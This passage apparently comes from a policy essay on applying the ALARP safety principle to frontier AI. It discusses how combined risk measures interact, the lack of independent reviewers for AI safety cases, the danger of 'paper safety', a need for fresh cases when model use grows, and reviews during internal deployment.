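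The record should show which measures the developer assessed together. Shulman and Thornley give an example in which an engineered pathogen has a 10% chance of infecting more than a thousand people and, if it does, a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. One measure halves the first probability and another halves the second. Either measure alone removes half a percentage point of risk, but whichever is adopted second removes only a quarter of a point. A developer that evaluated each measure as if the other were already in place would count only a quarter of a point for each, and could reject both.

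Somebody must also be able to reject the safety case. ONR reviews nuclear operators' safety cases and expects regular updates. In AI, the reviewers are mostly company bodies, such as the Google DeepMind safety councils listed in *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025). Some of these bodies may be independent in practice, but none is a public regulator. Koessler and colleagues point out that companies and governments each hold only part of the relevant information, so an outside reviewer would need access to both the models and government intelligence about likely attackers.

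Without such a reviewer, an ALARP case could easily become what safety engineers call "paper safety", a document that confirms what its writers already believed, as the Nimrod case did. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt makes a similar complaint about AI safety cases and argues that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead. A list of refused safeguards would help a little, because a reviewer can challenge each refusal separately, but it wouldn't reveal a danger that nobody had identified. Ziosi and colleagues warn that safety cases, which engineers designed for mature technical systems, may create a false sense of safety for this reason.

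The last requirement is a rule on scale and speed, which British law barely provides. In the monitoring example, full monitoring lowers the yearly risk from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 2,500. If use of the models then grew tenfold and risk grew in proportion, the yearly risk would be 1 in 250, four times the cap, even though each use was as safe as before. A regulator could require a new case whenever use grew by some multiple, a model gained much more freedom to act, or the developer began training a much more capable successor. The developer would have to show that a smaller or slower expansion would be grossly disproportionate, and would have to count the public benefits of expanding as well as its own profits.

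Most published work on AI safety cases deals with the decision to release a model, which is late for applying ALARP. Feakins and colleagues object that aircraft engines are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout development, not because the engines passed a final test. Developers also often use their most advanced systems internally before release, and according to Ziosi and colleagues, outsiders know far less about how developers decide what is safe at that stage. OpenAI's November 2026 account of its safeguards describes reviews before staff begin using a research model and again before release. These are better points for checks, but a model that passes both can then reach ten times as many users without another review.
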